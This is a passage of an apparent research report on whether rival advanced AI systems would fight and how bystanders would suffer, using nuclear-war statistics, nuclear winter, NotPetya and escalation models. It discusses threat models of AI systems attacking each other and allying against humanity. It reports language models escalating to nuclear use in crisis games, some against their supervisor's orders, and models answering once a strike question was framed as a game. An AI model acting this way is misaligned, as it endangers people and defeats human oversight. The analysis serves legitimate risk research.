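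Several accidents and false alarms could have led to nuclear war. In 1979 a training tape loaded into the American warning system made it show a large Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. In 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed missile into Pakistan. Governments have also misjudged each other. American officials who considered invading Cuba in 1962 did not know that Soviet troops there had battlefield nuclear weapons.

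Decades without a nuclear war do not show that the risk is small. Suppose that every year since the first Soviet test in 1949 had carried a 1% chance of nuclear war. The chance of reaching 2026 without one would still have been 46%. At the same rate, the chance of getting through the next hundred years without one would be 37%.

Nuclear deterrence also endangers people in countries that threaten no one. The theologian Paul Ramsey compared deterrence to preventing road accidents by tying babies to the bumpers of cars, which might work very well but would still be wrong. He was thinking of civilians in the enemy's cities. The case of neutral countries is odder because endangering them adds nothing to deterrence. A threat against Moscow is no more frightening if a war might also starve people in Nigeria. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that many states without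 nuclear weapons openly rejected deterrence in the 2017 treaty prohibiting the weapons, partly because of the possible effects on the climate.

### Why a few wars account for most of the deaths

Whether the pattern ended in 1945 is partly a statistical question, and it is hard to answer because wars vary so widely in size. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The smallest killed 1,000 soldiers, the minimum for inclusion, and the largest, the Second World War, killed 16.6 million.

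The sizes of wars fit a power law. Clauset estimates that wars at least ten times as deadly are about 30% as common. Of 100 wars that each kill at least 10,000 soldiers, about 30 kill at least 100,000, about 9 at least a million, and 2 or 3 at least 10 million. Each step up multiplies the deaths per war by ten and cuts the number of wars by about 70%, so the wars in each tenfold range kill about three times as many soldiers in total as those in the range below.

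Clauset calculates that if people's heights were distributed this way, most Americans would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people at random could go a long time without finding a giant, and until then would badly underestimate the average height.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, tried to correct for the rare wars missing from the historical record, assuming that no war can kill more people than are alive. For conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people, adjusted to today's world population, they estimated that the true average death toll is about twice the recorded average.

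### Has large war become less likely?

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case that war has declined in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Battle deaths fell from almost 300 per 100,000 people a year during the Second World War to less than 1 in the early twenty-first century, and the great powers stopped fighting one another. He attributed much of the decline to trade, democracy and changing attitudes, and doubted that nuclear weapons explained it. Argentina, for example, seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982 even though Britain had nuclear weapons.

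Cirillo and Taleb replied that the peace has been too short to prove anything. Their data cover 565 conflicts over two thousand years, including civil wars and mass killings by dictatorships. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average. If they come at random, the chance of 60 years without one is about 50%.

Pinker scaled old wars to today's population, which makes them look larger. Cirillo and Taleb object, but their conclusion mostly holds even with the adjustment. The average gap shrinks to 35 years and the chance of 60 quiet years falls to about 18%, so a quiet stretch that long would still not be very surprising. The adjustment seems reasonable for estimating one person's risk of dying in a war, though not for counting how many people wars kill. Pinker has pointed out that he never ruled out another enormous war.

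Clauset reached a similar conclusion by simulation, in work first published in 2018. He counted a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 soldiers, as a quarter of the 95 wars did. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, and only 5 from 1940 to 2003. He then kept the wars' real starting dates but gave each war a size drawn at random from the real sizes. In these simulated histories every war was equally likely to be large, yet 62% of them contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940.

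He estimated that the post-war pattern would have to last about another hundred years to be good evidence of a change. Even with no large wars after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter, and Russia has since started one by invading Ukraine. If nothing has changed, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43% per century.

Other researchers do find a change. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) cites studies that place it around 1950 or 1965, and one that also considered the 1830s, 1910 and 1994. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead* (2019), found no decline in how deadly wars become once they start. He found that states used force against one another more often during the Cold War, when nuclear deterrence was supposedly at its strongest, and less often after it ended.

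Clauset's test covers wars between any two states, but deterrence is a claim about only a few states. He told Nautilus that a model that included who fought, where and why might need fewer years of peace to detect a change. As a rough check, Levy's ten general wars came about once every 36 years between 1585 and 1945, a rate that gives about an 11% chance of 80 years without one. So the gap is somewhat unusual, and it would be odd if nuclear weapons had nothing to do with it. But Levy found that wars between great powers had been getting rarer for centuries before 1945, so deterrence can't be the whole explanation.

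### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear war could harm countries that no bomb hits, mainly by cooling the climate. Scientists named the extreme case "nuclear winter" in the 1980s.

1. The heat of the explosions sets cities alight, and the separate fires may merge into firestorms, which draw in air from all sides and send up a powerful column of smoke.
2. The smoke contains black soot. Rain soon washes out whatever stays below about 12 kilometres, but sunlight heats soot in the upper atmosphere and lifts it higher, where it can remain for years.
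3. Winds spread the soot around the world. It blocks sunlight, so the land cools and less rain falls.
4. Crops grow slowly or die of cold, especially in the northern countries that export much of the world's grain.
5. Governments stop exporting food to protect their own people, and countries that depend on imports run out.

The best-known estimate of the result is by the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues (2022). *Extinction of the human species*, a survey of threats to humanity, presents it alongside a much less severe forecast. Xia's team used a climate model to work out the temperature, sunlight and rain for six amounts of soot. They fed these into models of fisheries and of maize, rice, soybean and wheat crops. They assumed that all trade in food stops and that stored food is gone by the end of the first year. In the version below, each country also feeds people half the grain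 it would have given to animals.

| War | Weapons and size of each | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
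| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and allies–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column gives the number of people each country could not feed if it gave everyone else just enough to live on. In every case it is at least nine times the number of direct deaths. Harvests of the four crops fall by 7% in the smallest war and by about 90% in the largest. Even the 7% drop is bigger than any since records began in 1961.

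Most of the hungry would live in countries that took no part. In the 500-weapon case, the 2.5 billion people without food outnumber the combined population of India and Pakistan by more than a billion. The soot would also reduce food supplies less in those two countries than in colder ones. Available calories fall by 18% in India and 16% in Pakistan, but by 79% in the United States, 82% in China and 89% in Russia. The model leaves out bomb damage and fallout, so India and Pakistan would be far worse off than these figures suggest. The seven countries targeted in the largest war have a little over 2 billion people between them, so at least 3 billion of the starving would be elsewhere.

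These numbers may be too high. India and Pakistan together have roughly 350 warheads, not 500. The model does not account for farmers switching to hardier crops or for anyone growing food in new ways. But it also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser and the damage extra ultraviolet light would do to plants.

The assumption about trade matters a great deal. If countries shared all their food evenly, wasted none at home and ate the crops they now feed to animals, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Up to that amount, people in Xia's model starve as they do in Sen's theory, even though there is enough food in total. Indian provinces held back grain from Bengal in 1943, and frightened governments might do no better in a worldwide shortage.

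### How much soot would reach the upper atmosphere?

The main challenge comes from Los Alamos, one of the American laboratories that design nuclear weapons. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) modelled the smallest war in the table, with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons. They simulated the fires rather than assuming how much soot would rise high into the air. The fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but almost all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where rain soon removed it. Temperatures changed much less than in earlier studies, and no simulation produced a nuclear winter.

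However, when the Los Alamos team simulated putting 5 million tonnes of soot directly into the upper atmosphere, they got about the same cooling as the other researchers. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how cities would burn and how much of the soot would rise that high.

The climate scientist Alan Robock and others objected that Los Alamos had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, had left out the heat that forming clouds release, and had stopped the simulation too early. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team ran more simulations with different amounts of fuel, defended the wind speed and the length of the simulation, and accepted that their modeling of clouds needed more work. They also agreed that their simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, which are mostly concrete.

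A second weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, found that both sides could be right, depending on how much fuel the fires had. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), simulated fires that burned 10 kg of material per square metre had no effect on average global temperature. With 160 kg per square metre and a hundred simultaneous firestorms, the soot rose high enough to cool the surface. It blocked sunlight for about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations.

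Ross points out that university scientists have mostly found severe effects, while those at weapons laboratories have mostly doubted them. He thinks the laboratories' interests help to explain this. He may be right, but many of the university scientists want nuclear disarmament, so they have a stake in the answer too. The Livermore result also doesn't fit the pattern very well, since a weapons laboratory found that serious cooling was possible.

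The National Academies committee did no modelling of its own and did not settle the dispute. It concluded that each step from the explosions to the famine adds uncertainty, and that the fires and people's reactions are among the least understood. It also thought some earlier studies had used unrealistic wars. For future research it proposed four scenarios, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and suggested that a country would be more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it. The largest scenario is less than half the size of the largest war in Xia's study.

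Newer work has added detail without resolving the question of soot. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) finds that even a war between India and Pakistan that produced 5 million tonnes of soot would cause thousands of extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

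### What the lower estimates leave standing

The lower estimates make it doubtful that a small nuclear war would starve hundreds of millions of people in distant countries, but they are much weaker evidence about a general war. Reisner and colleagues modelled 100 small weapons, with a combined explosive power less than 1% of that in Xia's largest war. A war among most of today's great powers would burn more cities of more kinds, some with plenty of fuel, and might produce a dangerous amount of soot even if only a small share of the smoke rose high enough.

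Countries outside a nuclear war would suffer even if it did not cool the climate. Robock, Toon and colleagues (2019), in *How an India-Pakistan nuclear war could start—and have global consequences*, estimate that a war between the two countries would kill 50 to 125 million people directly, and a large share of the dead would be children. India has recently supplied about 40% of the world's rice exports, so importers in West Africa and elsewhere would lose much of their supply at once. Mount Lebanon's famine also followed a loss of trade. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a "limited" exchange could sharply raise food prices and cause economic shocks far from the explosions.

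The danger would vary among countries outside the war. *No Place to Hide?* suggests that the Southern Hemisphere might fare better, and in Xia's model Australia could still feed itself after the largest war. Poor countries that import their food would be in much more danger.

The astronomer Carl Sagan argued in the 1980s that nuclear winter would harm even an attacker who faced no retaliation, an idea later called "self-assured destruction". If governments believed this, they would expect to suffer some of the same harm as bystanders, and so would have another reason not to fight. A government that doubted it would lack that reason, but if it was wrong, a war would still cause the famine.

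A nuclear general war might also break the historical pattern by leaving no great power standing, but that would not help the countries outside it. Ó Gráda estimates that the two world wars killed about 100 million people, an average of 50 million each. Direct deaths alone in the largest war Xia models would be about seven times that average, and famine would raise the toll to more than a hundred times the average. To keep the average toll over time from rising, deterrence would have to make general war at least seven times rarer, and perhaps a hundred times rarer if famine is counted. Deterrence may have made general war seven times rarer, but 80 years is far too short a time to show that it has made it a hundred times rarer.

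## Whether AI systems that balance one another would fight

Premise 4 is that AI systems that balance one another would sometimes fight, as the great powers did. No such balance has existed yet, so history can't show whether they would. There are theories about when such systems would have reason to fight, and experiments in which language models (AI systems that produce text) play the leaders of states in a crisis.

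### The hope placed in many systems

In *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein (not the political scientist Joshua Goldstein cited earlier) argue that people would probably be safer with several superintelligent AI systems than with one. If each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned, and one defeats all the others, the winner has a 10% chance of being aligned. If many survive instead, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and people will have some advocates. People might also have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states sometimes do.

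The argument works best if each system's chance of being aligned is independent of the others'. If that chance is 10%, the chance that at least one system is aligned is 65% with ten systems and 88% with twenty. But if developers all train their systems in much the same way, the systems might all be aligned or all be misaligned, and the chance with twenty would then be 10%, the same as with one. The actual chance is probably somewhere in between.

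Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that lasting conflict could make humanity a "civilian casualty" even if many of the systems are aligned. They tentatively prefer a multipolar outcome, which they think becomes the safer one as such conflict becomes less likely. They don't estimate how likely the conflict is, so their hope depends on premise 4 being false, or at least on the fighting being rare.

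### When a rival survives

Most of the paper is about whether one system or several would survive. In the simplest model, one system gets a head start and prepares an attack that would permanently disable its rival, while the rival prepares a defence. The first system wins if preparing the attack takes less time than its head start plus the time the rival needs to prepare the defence.

If the attack takes 30 days to prepare and the rival starts a 10-day defence 15 days after the first system begins, the defence is ready on day 25, five days before the attack, and the rival survives. With a lag of 25 days, the defence would not be ready until day 35, and the first system would win. Scarce computing power could still save the rival if it doubled both preparation times but left the lag at 25 days, because the defence would then be ready on day 45 and the attack on day 60.

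Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that the attacker will have the advantage in practice. Research on cyberattacks suggests that attack is easier than defence when both sides spend little, because the defender has to find the same flaw the attacker found. As spending rises, the advantage may pass to the defender because it can repair nearly all its flaws. The second system could also lag the first by months while an attack takes only days, in which case the first wins before its rival has started.

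In the first example, the result counts as multipolar in the model because both systems are still there on day 31, even though one has just attacked the other. The outcome that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer can therefore include the fighting they worry about.

In a later version of the model, the first system can choose whether to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60, and a failed attack at 40. It will attack if it thinks it has more than a one-in-three chance of success. If retaliation reduced the value of a failed attack to 0, it would need more than a 60% chance. Having more rivals also discourages attack. A system with an 80% chance of disabling each of five rivals, independently, has only a 33% chance of disabling all of them. A system that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, since another system might strike while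 it is still preparing.

Every version assumes that the systems cannot avoid conflict by bargaining, and some of the practical advice depends on this assumption. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest keeping the systems ignorant of one another's capabilities, so that none is confident enough to attack. But in Fearon's account, such ignorance is a cause of war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that information helps only those who can make a bargain and keep it. Secrecy between AI systems would therefore make them safer only if they cannot bargain, and would otherwise make war more likely.

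### Why advanced systems might keep the peace

AI systems that went to war would waste computers, energy and time that they could have divided instead, so they have the usual reason to bargain. They might also be able to make promises that governments can't.

AI systems could check one another's promises by reading each other's code. Germany had no comparable way to check a Russian promise in 1914. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it chooses. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If both players submit a program that cooperates only with an identical program and otherwise betrays, the two programs cooperate. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because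 the other player's program would then betray.

Two systems might also merge their aims by building a joint successor and handing it everything they control. The successor would pursue a mixture of both systems' goals, weighted by each system's strength. In the earlier ten-year example, a successor designed to split the prize evenly would solve the commitment problem, because no separate rising power would remain to break its promise.

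Systems built from the same underlying model may have another reason for restraint. Each can expect the other to reason as it does, so one that decides to attack should expect to be attacked. Some decision theorists think this is a good reason to cooperate. Others reply that a system should ignore the resemblance because its choice doesn't cause the other's.

Strength might also shift slowly. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, argues that several rival systems are more likely than a single winner, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware limits growth and the leading systems are close in capability. If he is right, the systems would have time to adjust their bargains as their strength changed. In Powell's account, that would remove much of the reason for preventive war.

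These arguments are mostly theoretical and would be hard to put into practice. Reading a rival's code helps only if the rival is running that code and has no hidden copies elsewhere. The behaviour of today's systems comes from billions of learned numbers, which nobody can check line by line. Showing them to a rival might also show it where to attack, much as Japan could have ruined its 1904 war plan by explaining it. A merger is risky during the handover, because whichever system gives up its computers first is at the other's mercy.

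AI systems that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. If two systems each commit to fight unless they get 60% of the same prize, war is certain.

### Why they might fight anyway

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's account to a war between AI systems and humanity. Some of his reasons carry over better than others to a war between two AI systems.

His first reason is that the two sides would disagree about who would win, because test scores do not translate into odds of victory, the weapons would be largely digital, and nobody has fought such a war before. The same would be true of two AI systems. He also expects people to underestimate AI and to analyse evidence differently from it, but this matters less when both sides are AI systems, especially if developers trained them on similar data.

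Bluffing could be a worse problem between AI systems than between states. A government can parade its tanks without weakening them, but the best weapon in a cyberattack is often a flaw the victim does not know about. A system that revealed the flaw to prove its strength would let its rival repair it.

Sudden shifts in strength are the most worrying of Goldstein's mechanisms. AI systems tend to improve as developers use more data and computing power, some abilities appear abruptly, and AI systems may increasingly improve themselves. In a conflict between AI and humanity, both sides would know which one was gaining strength, but either of two rival AI systems might suddenly jump ahead. In the earlier example, a fall in one side's chance of winning from 50% to just below 42% by the next year was enough to cause a war. One successful training run could plausibly change the chances that much within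 weeks.

A rising system might prevent a fight by sharing its gains. Software is easy to copy, so it could give its rival the same upgrade. This would be a modern form of the old practice of compensation, but without taking anyone's land. The rising system would lose its advantage, though, and its rival would have to consider whether the upgrade was a trap.

Some bargains also change each side's odds of winning a later fight. Goldstein borrows Fearon's example of the Golan Heights, high ground that gives a military advantage to whoever holds it. For AI systems, the equivalent would be computer chips. A system that gives up chips today will be weaker in the next round of bargaining, so it may prefer to fight before giving up any.

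Goldstein's last mechanism is about how far a war would spread. Enemies have often limited wars by respecting lines that both could recognise, such as a coast, a border or the difference between soldiers and civilians. He thinks AI and humanity would lack such lines, partly because AI systems might have no cities or civilians that people could spare in return. Two AI systems would be more alike, so they might agree to leave each other's data centres or stored copies alone, and their wars might be smaller. But unlike an agreement about data centres, an agreement to spare people would not protect anything of either system's own.

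The arguments for peace are mostly about mature systems that have learned to check one another, while the arguments for war are mostly about an earlier period, when systems can already do serious damage, their strength changes quickly, and they have no reliable way to verify a promise. Both could be right about their own period, and one dangerous period is enough to make premise 4 true.

### Language models in simulated crises

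Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first experiments of this kind, in which five language models each played the leaders of eight imaginary countries. All five models tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results from 2025 with twelve later models. Some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not solve the problem.

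In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play a longer crisis game against one another and against copies of themselves. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Each player led one of two imaginary nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The available actions, about 30 in all, ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total.

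| Share of its games in which each model reached this level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signals, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of battlefield nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. All-out war was much rarer, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a player's move with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

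GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, mostly because they exploited its restraint. In games with a deadline, it escalated much more and won six of eight.

The games between copies of the same model are a small test of the idea that similar systems will keep the peace. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals, while two copies of Claude crossed the nuclear threshold by turn 4 and finished the game on turn 7. The players were not identical, since each copy played a different leader with a different personality, but similarity alone did not prevent a war.

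Payne's rules make the results look more alarming than they are. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, one side's gain was the other's loss, and deaths did not affect who won. Peace left the two sides no more to divide than war did, so a model that refused to concede was not giving up a better deal. In the scenarios about rising and declining powers, the models always reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted, which Payne takes as strong support for theories of power transition. But their instructions included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this warning when it explained its choice.

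A larger and more recent study found much less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models several versions of 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but the rate of choosing a nuclear threat ranged from 8% to 22% across models.

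Part of the gap arises because one study counted individual answers and Payne's counted whole games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it. In fact, 95% did. The competitive rules probably explain much of the remaining difference, although the two studies also used mostly different models.

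The answers in the larger study were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24%, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States. The researchers point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy. The gap also suggests that the models were partly playing the role of the country they had been given, which is weak evidence of any aims of their own.

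*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) shows how much an experiment's design can shape its result. Only one of the two countries has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins the game at once, so a launch is always the best move. A model that recommends it may be aggressive or may just be good at the game. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the question was framed as a move in an academic game.

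The language models in these experiments had nothing at stake, whereas the systems in premise 4 would be protecting their own aims and perhaps their own existence. Those systems would also have options that the games left out, such as inspecting each other's code or building a joint successor. The experiments are better evidence about the danger of using language models to advise governments than about wars between AI systems.

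One of Payne's findings bears on premise 4. The models usually predicted one another fairly well, but made serious mistakes when a deadline changed how an opponent behaved. In two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. If an AI system's behaviour can change this much with its circumstances, its past conduct is a poor guide for its rivals, and they are more likely to disagree about who would win or back down.

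### A peace that leaves people out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, thinks people would still not be safe if premise 4 were wrong and advanced systems avoided war. In his view, systems that can verify one another's intentions would form a natural coalition, with a balance of power among them that excludes people. Humans could not join because they could not check a superintelligence's code. He imagines twenty superintelligences with different aims sharing a world with humanity, and expects them to cooperate with one another but not with humans. *a common sense case for mutually misaligned agis allying* uses similar reasoning to argue that misaligned systems would become allies if people tried to keep them in check by playing them off against each other.

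Yudkowsky's point fits the history well. Russia, Prussia and Austria kept the peace among themselves in 1772 by dividing Polish land. In the decades before 1914, the European powers took most of Africa without going to war with one another over it, and the people living there gained nothing from this peace.

Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of Quora, objected that lawyers on opposite sides of a case also share a language and deal with one another repeatedly, yet the legal system mostly works for their clients. Yudkowsky replied that lawyers could not kill everyone else even if they wanted to. Another objection is that AI systems of limited power would still benefit from laws and trade, including trade with people. That seems right as long as people have something to offer or can do damage if the systems cheat them, but people could have less to offer and less ability to do damage as the systems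 improve.

Yudkowsky's argument is weaker if some of the systems are aligned. If aligned systems held a tenth of the total strength, they might be able to demand about a tenth of what the systems divided, and that could be plenty for people to live on. But the other systems would need a reason to give them that share. In the earlier example with three powers, B kept C alive because it might need C as an ally against A. If the other systems could stay united, they would have nine tenths of the strength, so they would not need the aligned systems as allies and could take the aligned systems' share by force.

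## How people could be hurt in a conflict among AI systems

Premise 5 is that fights among AI systems would hurt people the way general wars hurt bystanders. To test it, suppose that two AI systems of similar strength fight and neither aims to harm people. People could still suffer if the systems attacked things that people also depend on, used weapons that spread, took resources that people need, or retaliated automatically until nobody could stop them.

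### Attacks on shared power and networks

An AI system runs on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and network connections. Hospitals, water pumps, banks and food warehouses often depend on the same power stations and cables, and many of their operators rent computing from the same data centres. Disabling a rival system could therefore also cut people off from essential services, just as American bombing of Vietnam's railways helped to keep rice from the starving north.

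Iran's war with the United States and Israel in 2026 provided a small example. In March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, Fortune (2026) reported. Amazon divides each region into zones so that if one fails, the others can take over, but the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates. Tom's Hardware lists several large banks, two payment firms and a ride and delivery app among the businesses disrupted. Six months later, Amazon still could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of those zones (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

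The reported harm was mostly to business and records. A long blackout would be much more dangerous. Water pumps and sewage works would stop, refrigerated medicine would spoil, and shops could neither take payment nor reorder food. Hospitals have generators, but these need fuel deliveries. Russian hackers have already used malicious software to cause blackouts in Ukraine, according to the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*. Those blackouts lasted only hours. Most places can cope with a day without power, but a month without it in winter could kill a great many people.

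### NotPetya and other weapons that spread

Malware can spread far beyond its target, much as typhus spread through Germany in 1813. The best documented case is NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released on 27 June 2017 to cripple Ukrainian infrastructure.

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) traces the effects of the NotPetya malware on companies outside Ukraine. Hackers had hidden it in accounting software that Ukrainian firms used to report their taxes. It looked like ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, but the hackers had no way to unlock the files. It spread between networks using a tool that the American National Security Agency had developed and another group of hackers had leaked. Foreign companies with Ukrainian subsidiaries caught it through their own internal networks.

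Eight large companies outside Ukraine and Russia lost a combined total of about $1.8 billion. The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, and the halt in its operations caused chaos at ports around the world. The drug company Merck lost $670 million and could not supply some vaccines to the American public health agency. In Pennsylvania, a health system with two hospitals went about a week without the computer systems it used for surgery, radiology and cardiology.

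Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the eight companies' customers lost $7.3 billion, about four times the companies' direct losses, and call the estimate conservative. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most, as Mount Lebanon did when it lost the silk trade. The study found no significant effect on the customers' own customers.

The usual estimate of the worldwide loss from the NotPetya malware is $10 billion. An analysis from the Irregular Warfare Initiative accounted for only about $4.9 billion of this, of which at most $560 million was in Ukraine. However, Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the security firm ESET's claim that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. ESET was probably counting infections, which would mean that most of the infected computers were in Ukraine even though most of the financial loss was elsewhere.

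NotPetya also infected Russian companies. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's analysis puts their losses at about $245 million, a rough guess based largely on the losses of Western firms. Even if the true figure was several times higher, Russia bore only a small part of the damage. As in the earlier bargaining example, losses that fall on others give an attacker little reason for restraint.

NotPetya is good evidence that spillover happens, but poor evidence that it kills on a large scale. It caused no confirmed deaths, and the $10 billion loss was about 0.01% of the world's output that year. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's analysis, the world absorbed the loss easily and fears of spillover are exaggerated. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, while its staff handled about 80% of the usual volume by hand.

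A company might not be able to recover from a conflict between AI systems the way Maersk recovered from NotPetya. NotPetya was a single attack, but an AI system at war could strike again during the repairs. Maersk's staff could also still do the work on paper, which would be harder at a company that had spent years handing that work to machines.

A biological weapon could spread too, and it would not infect the AI system that released it. An AI system would have little reason to use a disease against another unless its rival depended on people, such as soldiers or technicians. Those people would be the targets, but the disease would also reach everyone else. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a human version of this danger. In its story, a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine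 for its own staff. The company hopes to bargain with the vaccine, but the bargaining fails and most people die.

### Food and electricity diverted to the fight

People could also face shortages if the AI systems used more resources to fight each other, as Bengal ran short of grain when ships were carrying war supplies.

Suppose a region produces 100 units of electricity, of which people use 80 and an AI system uses 20. Attacks destroy power stations that supplied 30 units, and the system doubles its use to 40 to fight. People are left with 30 units, over 60% less than before, although the total supply has fallen by only 30%.

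The system would not have to seize electricity if it could outbid households and farms for it, much as people in Sen's theory of famine starve because they cannot afford the food that exists. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, which involves no war between machines, robots produce and consume most of the world's goods. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most people starve, though nobody intended it. A war would make the machines' demand for electricity more urgent.

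That story requires a machine economy far larger than today's. Data centres use only a few per cent of the world's electricity and hardly any farmland. A government that still controlled distribution could also ration supplies, as Britain did with food in the Second World War.

*AI and the Probability of Conflict* describes a possible quieter contest in which each side does a great deal of minor damage that its rival cannot detect. It suggests that the strain on resources might limit how intense such a contest became, but this would protect people only if the systems reached that limit before they took what people needed.

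### Automated escalation

In 1914 alliances turned a local quarrel into a general war within weeks, and automated defences could do the same faster. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI systems already recommend actions to commanders in battle, and warns that systems which adapt to one another can produce dangerous feedback loops.

Suppose that each side's machines answer an attack with one and a half times the force they received. After ten answers, the force is nearly 58 times the original, and if each answer takes ten minutes, this takes less than two hours. If the machines instead answer with only 80% of the force they received, the fighting fades, and all the attacks together add up to five times the first. Small differences in the rules can therefore determine whether an incident ends or becomes a war.

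Stock markets have had a feedback loop of this kind. On 6 May 2010, American share prices had already fallen when automated trading helped drive them down another 5% to 6% within minutes. A five-second pause in trading on one important market helped stop the fall, and prices soon recovered. The exchange could impose the pause because all the traders in that market used its system. Two hostile powers have no such authority over them, so they would have to agree on a pause beforehand.

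Critch and Tsimerman describe an extreme case of automated escalation. In their scenario, robots make countries less dependent on trade, so governments have less to lose from war and prepare for it more. They give AI systems control of fleets of millions of drones because the systems can coordinate them faster than people can. Leaders who want to look tough during negotiations write stricter limits into the drones' instructions. When one side crosses a limit, the other side's drones retaliate too hard and cross another limit, which triggers another response. Leaders find the process hard to reverse and fear looking weak if they try. The machines keep fighting, and the war eventually kills almost everyone.

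Critch and Tsimerman classify these deaths as intentional because somebody meant to kill at the start, even if only a few people. In this report's terms, many of the victims would have suffered collateral harm.

The scenario shows that such an outcome is possible, but not that it is likely. Governments would have to hand over control, write in rigid limits, set the responses too high and fail to switch the machines off, and the war would have to reach almost everyone. If each of these five steps had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have about a 17% chance. Real escalation could also stop much earlier if the drones ran out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more general point that evidence of a harmful mechanism is not evidence that it would lead to a permanent catastrophe. But premise 5 does not require human extinction, which the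 world wars never came close to causing.

### Smaller wars

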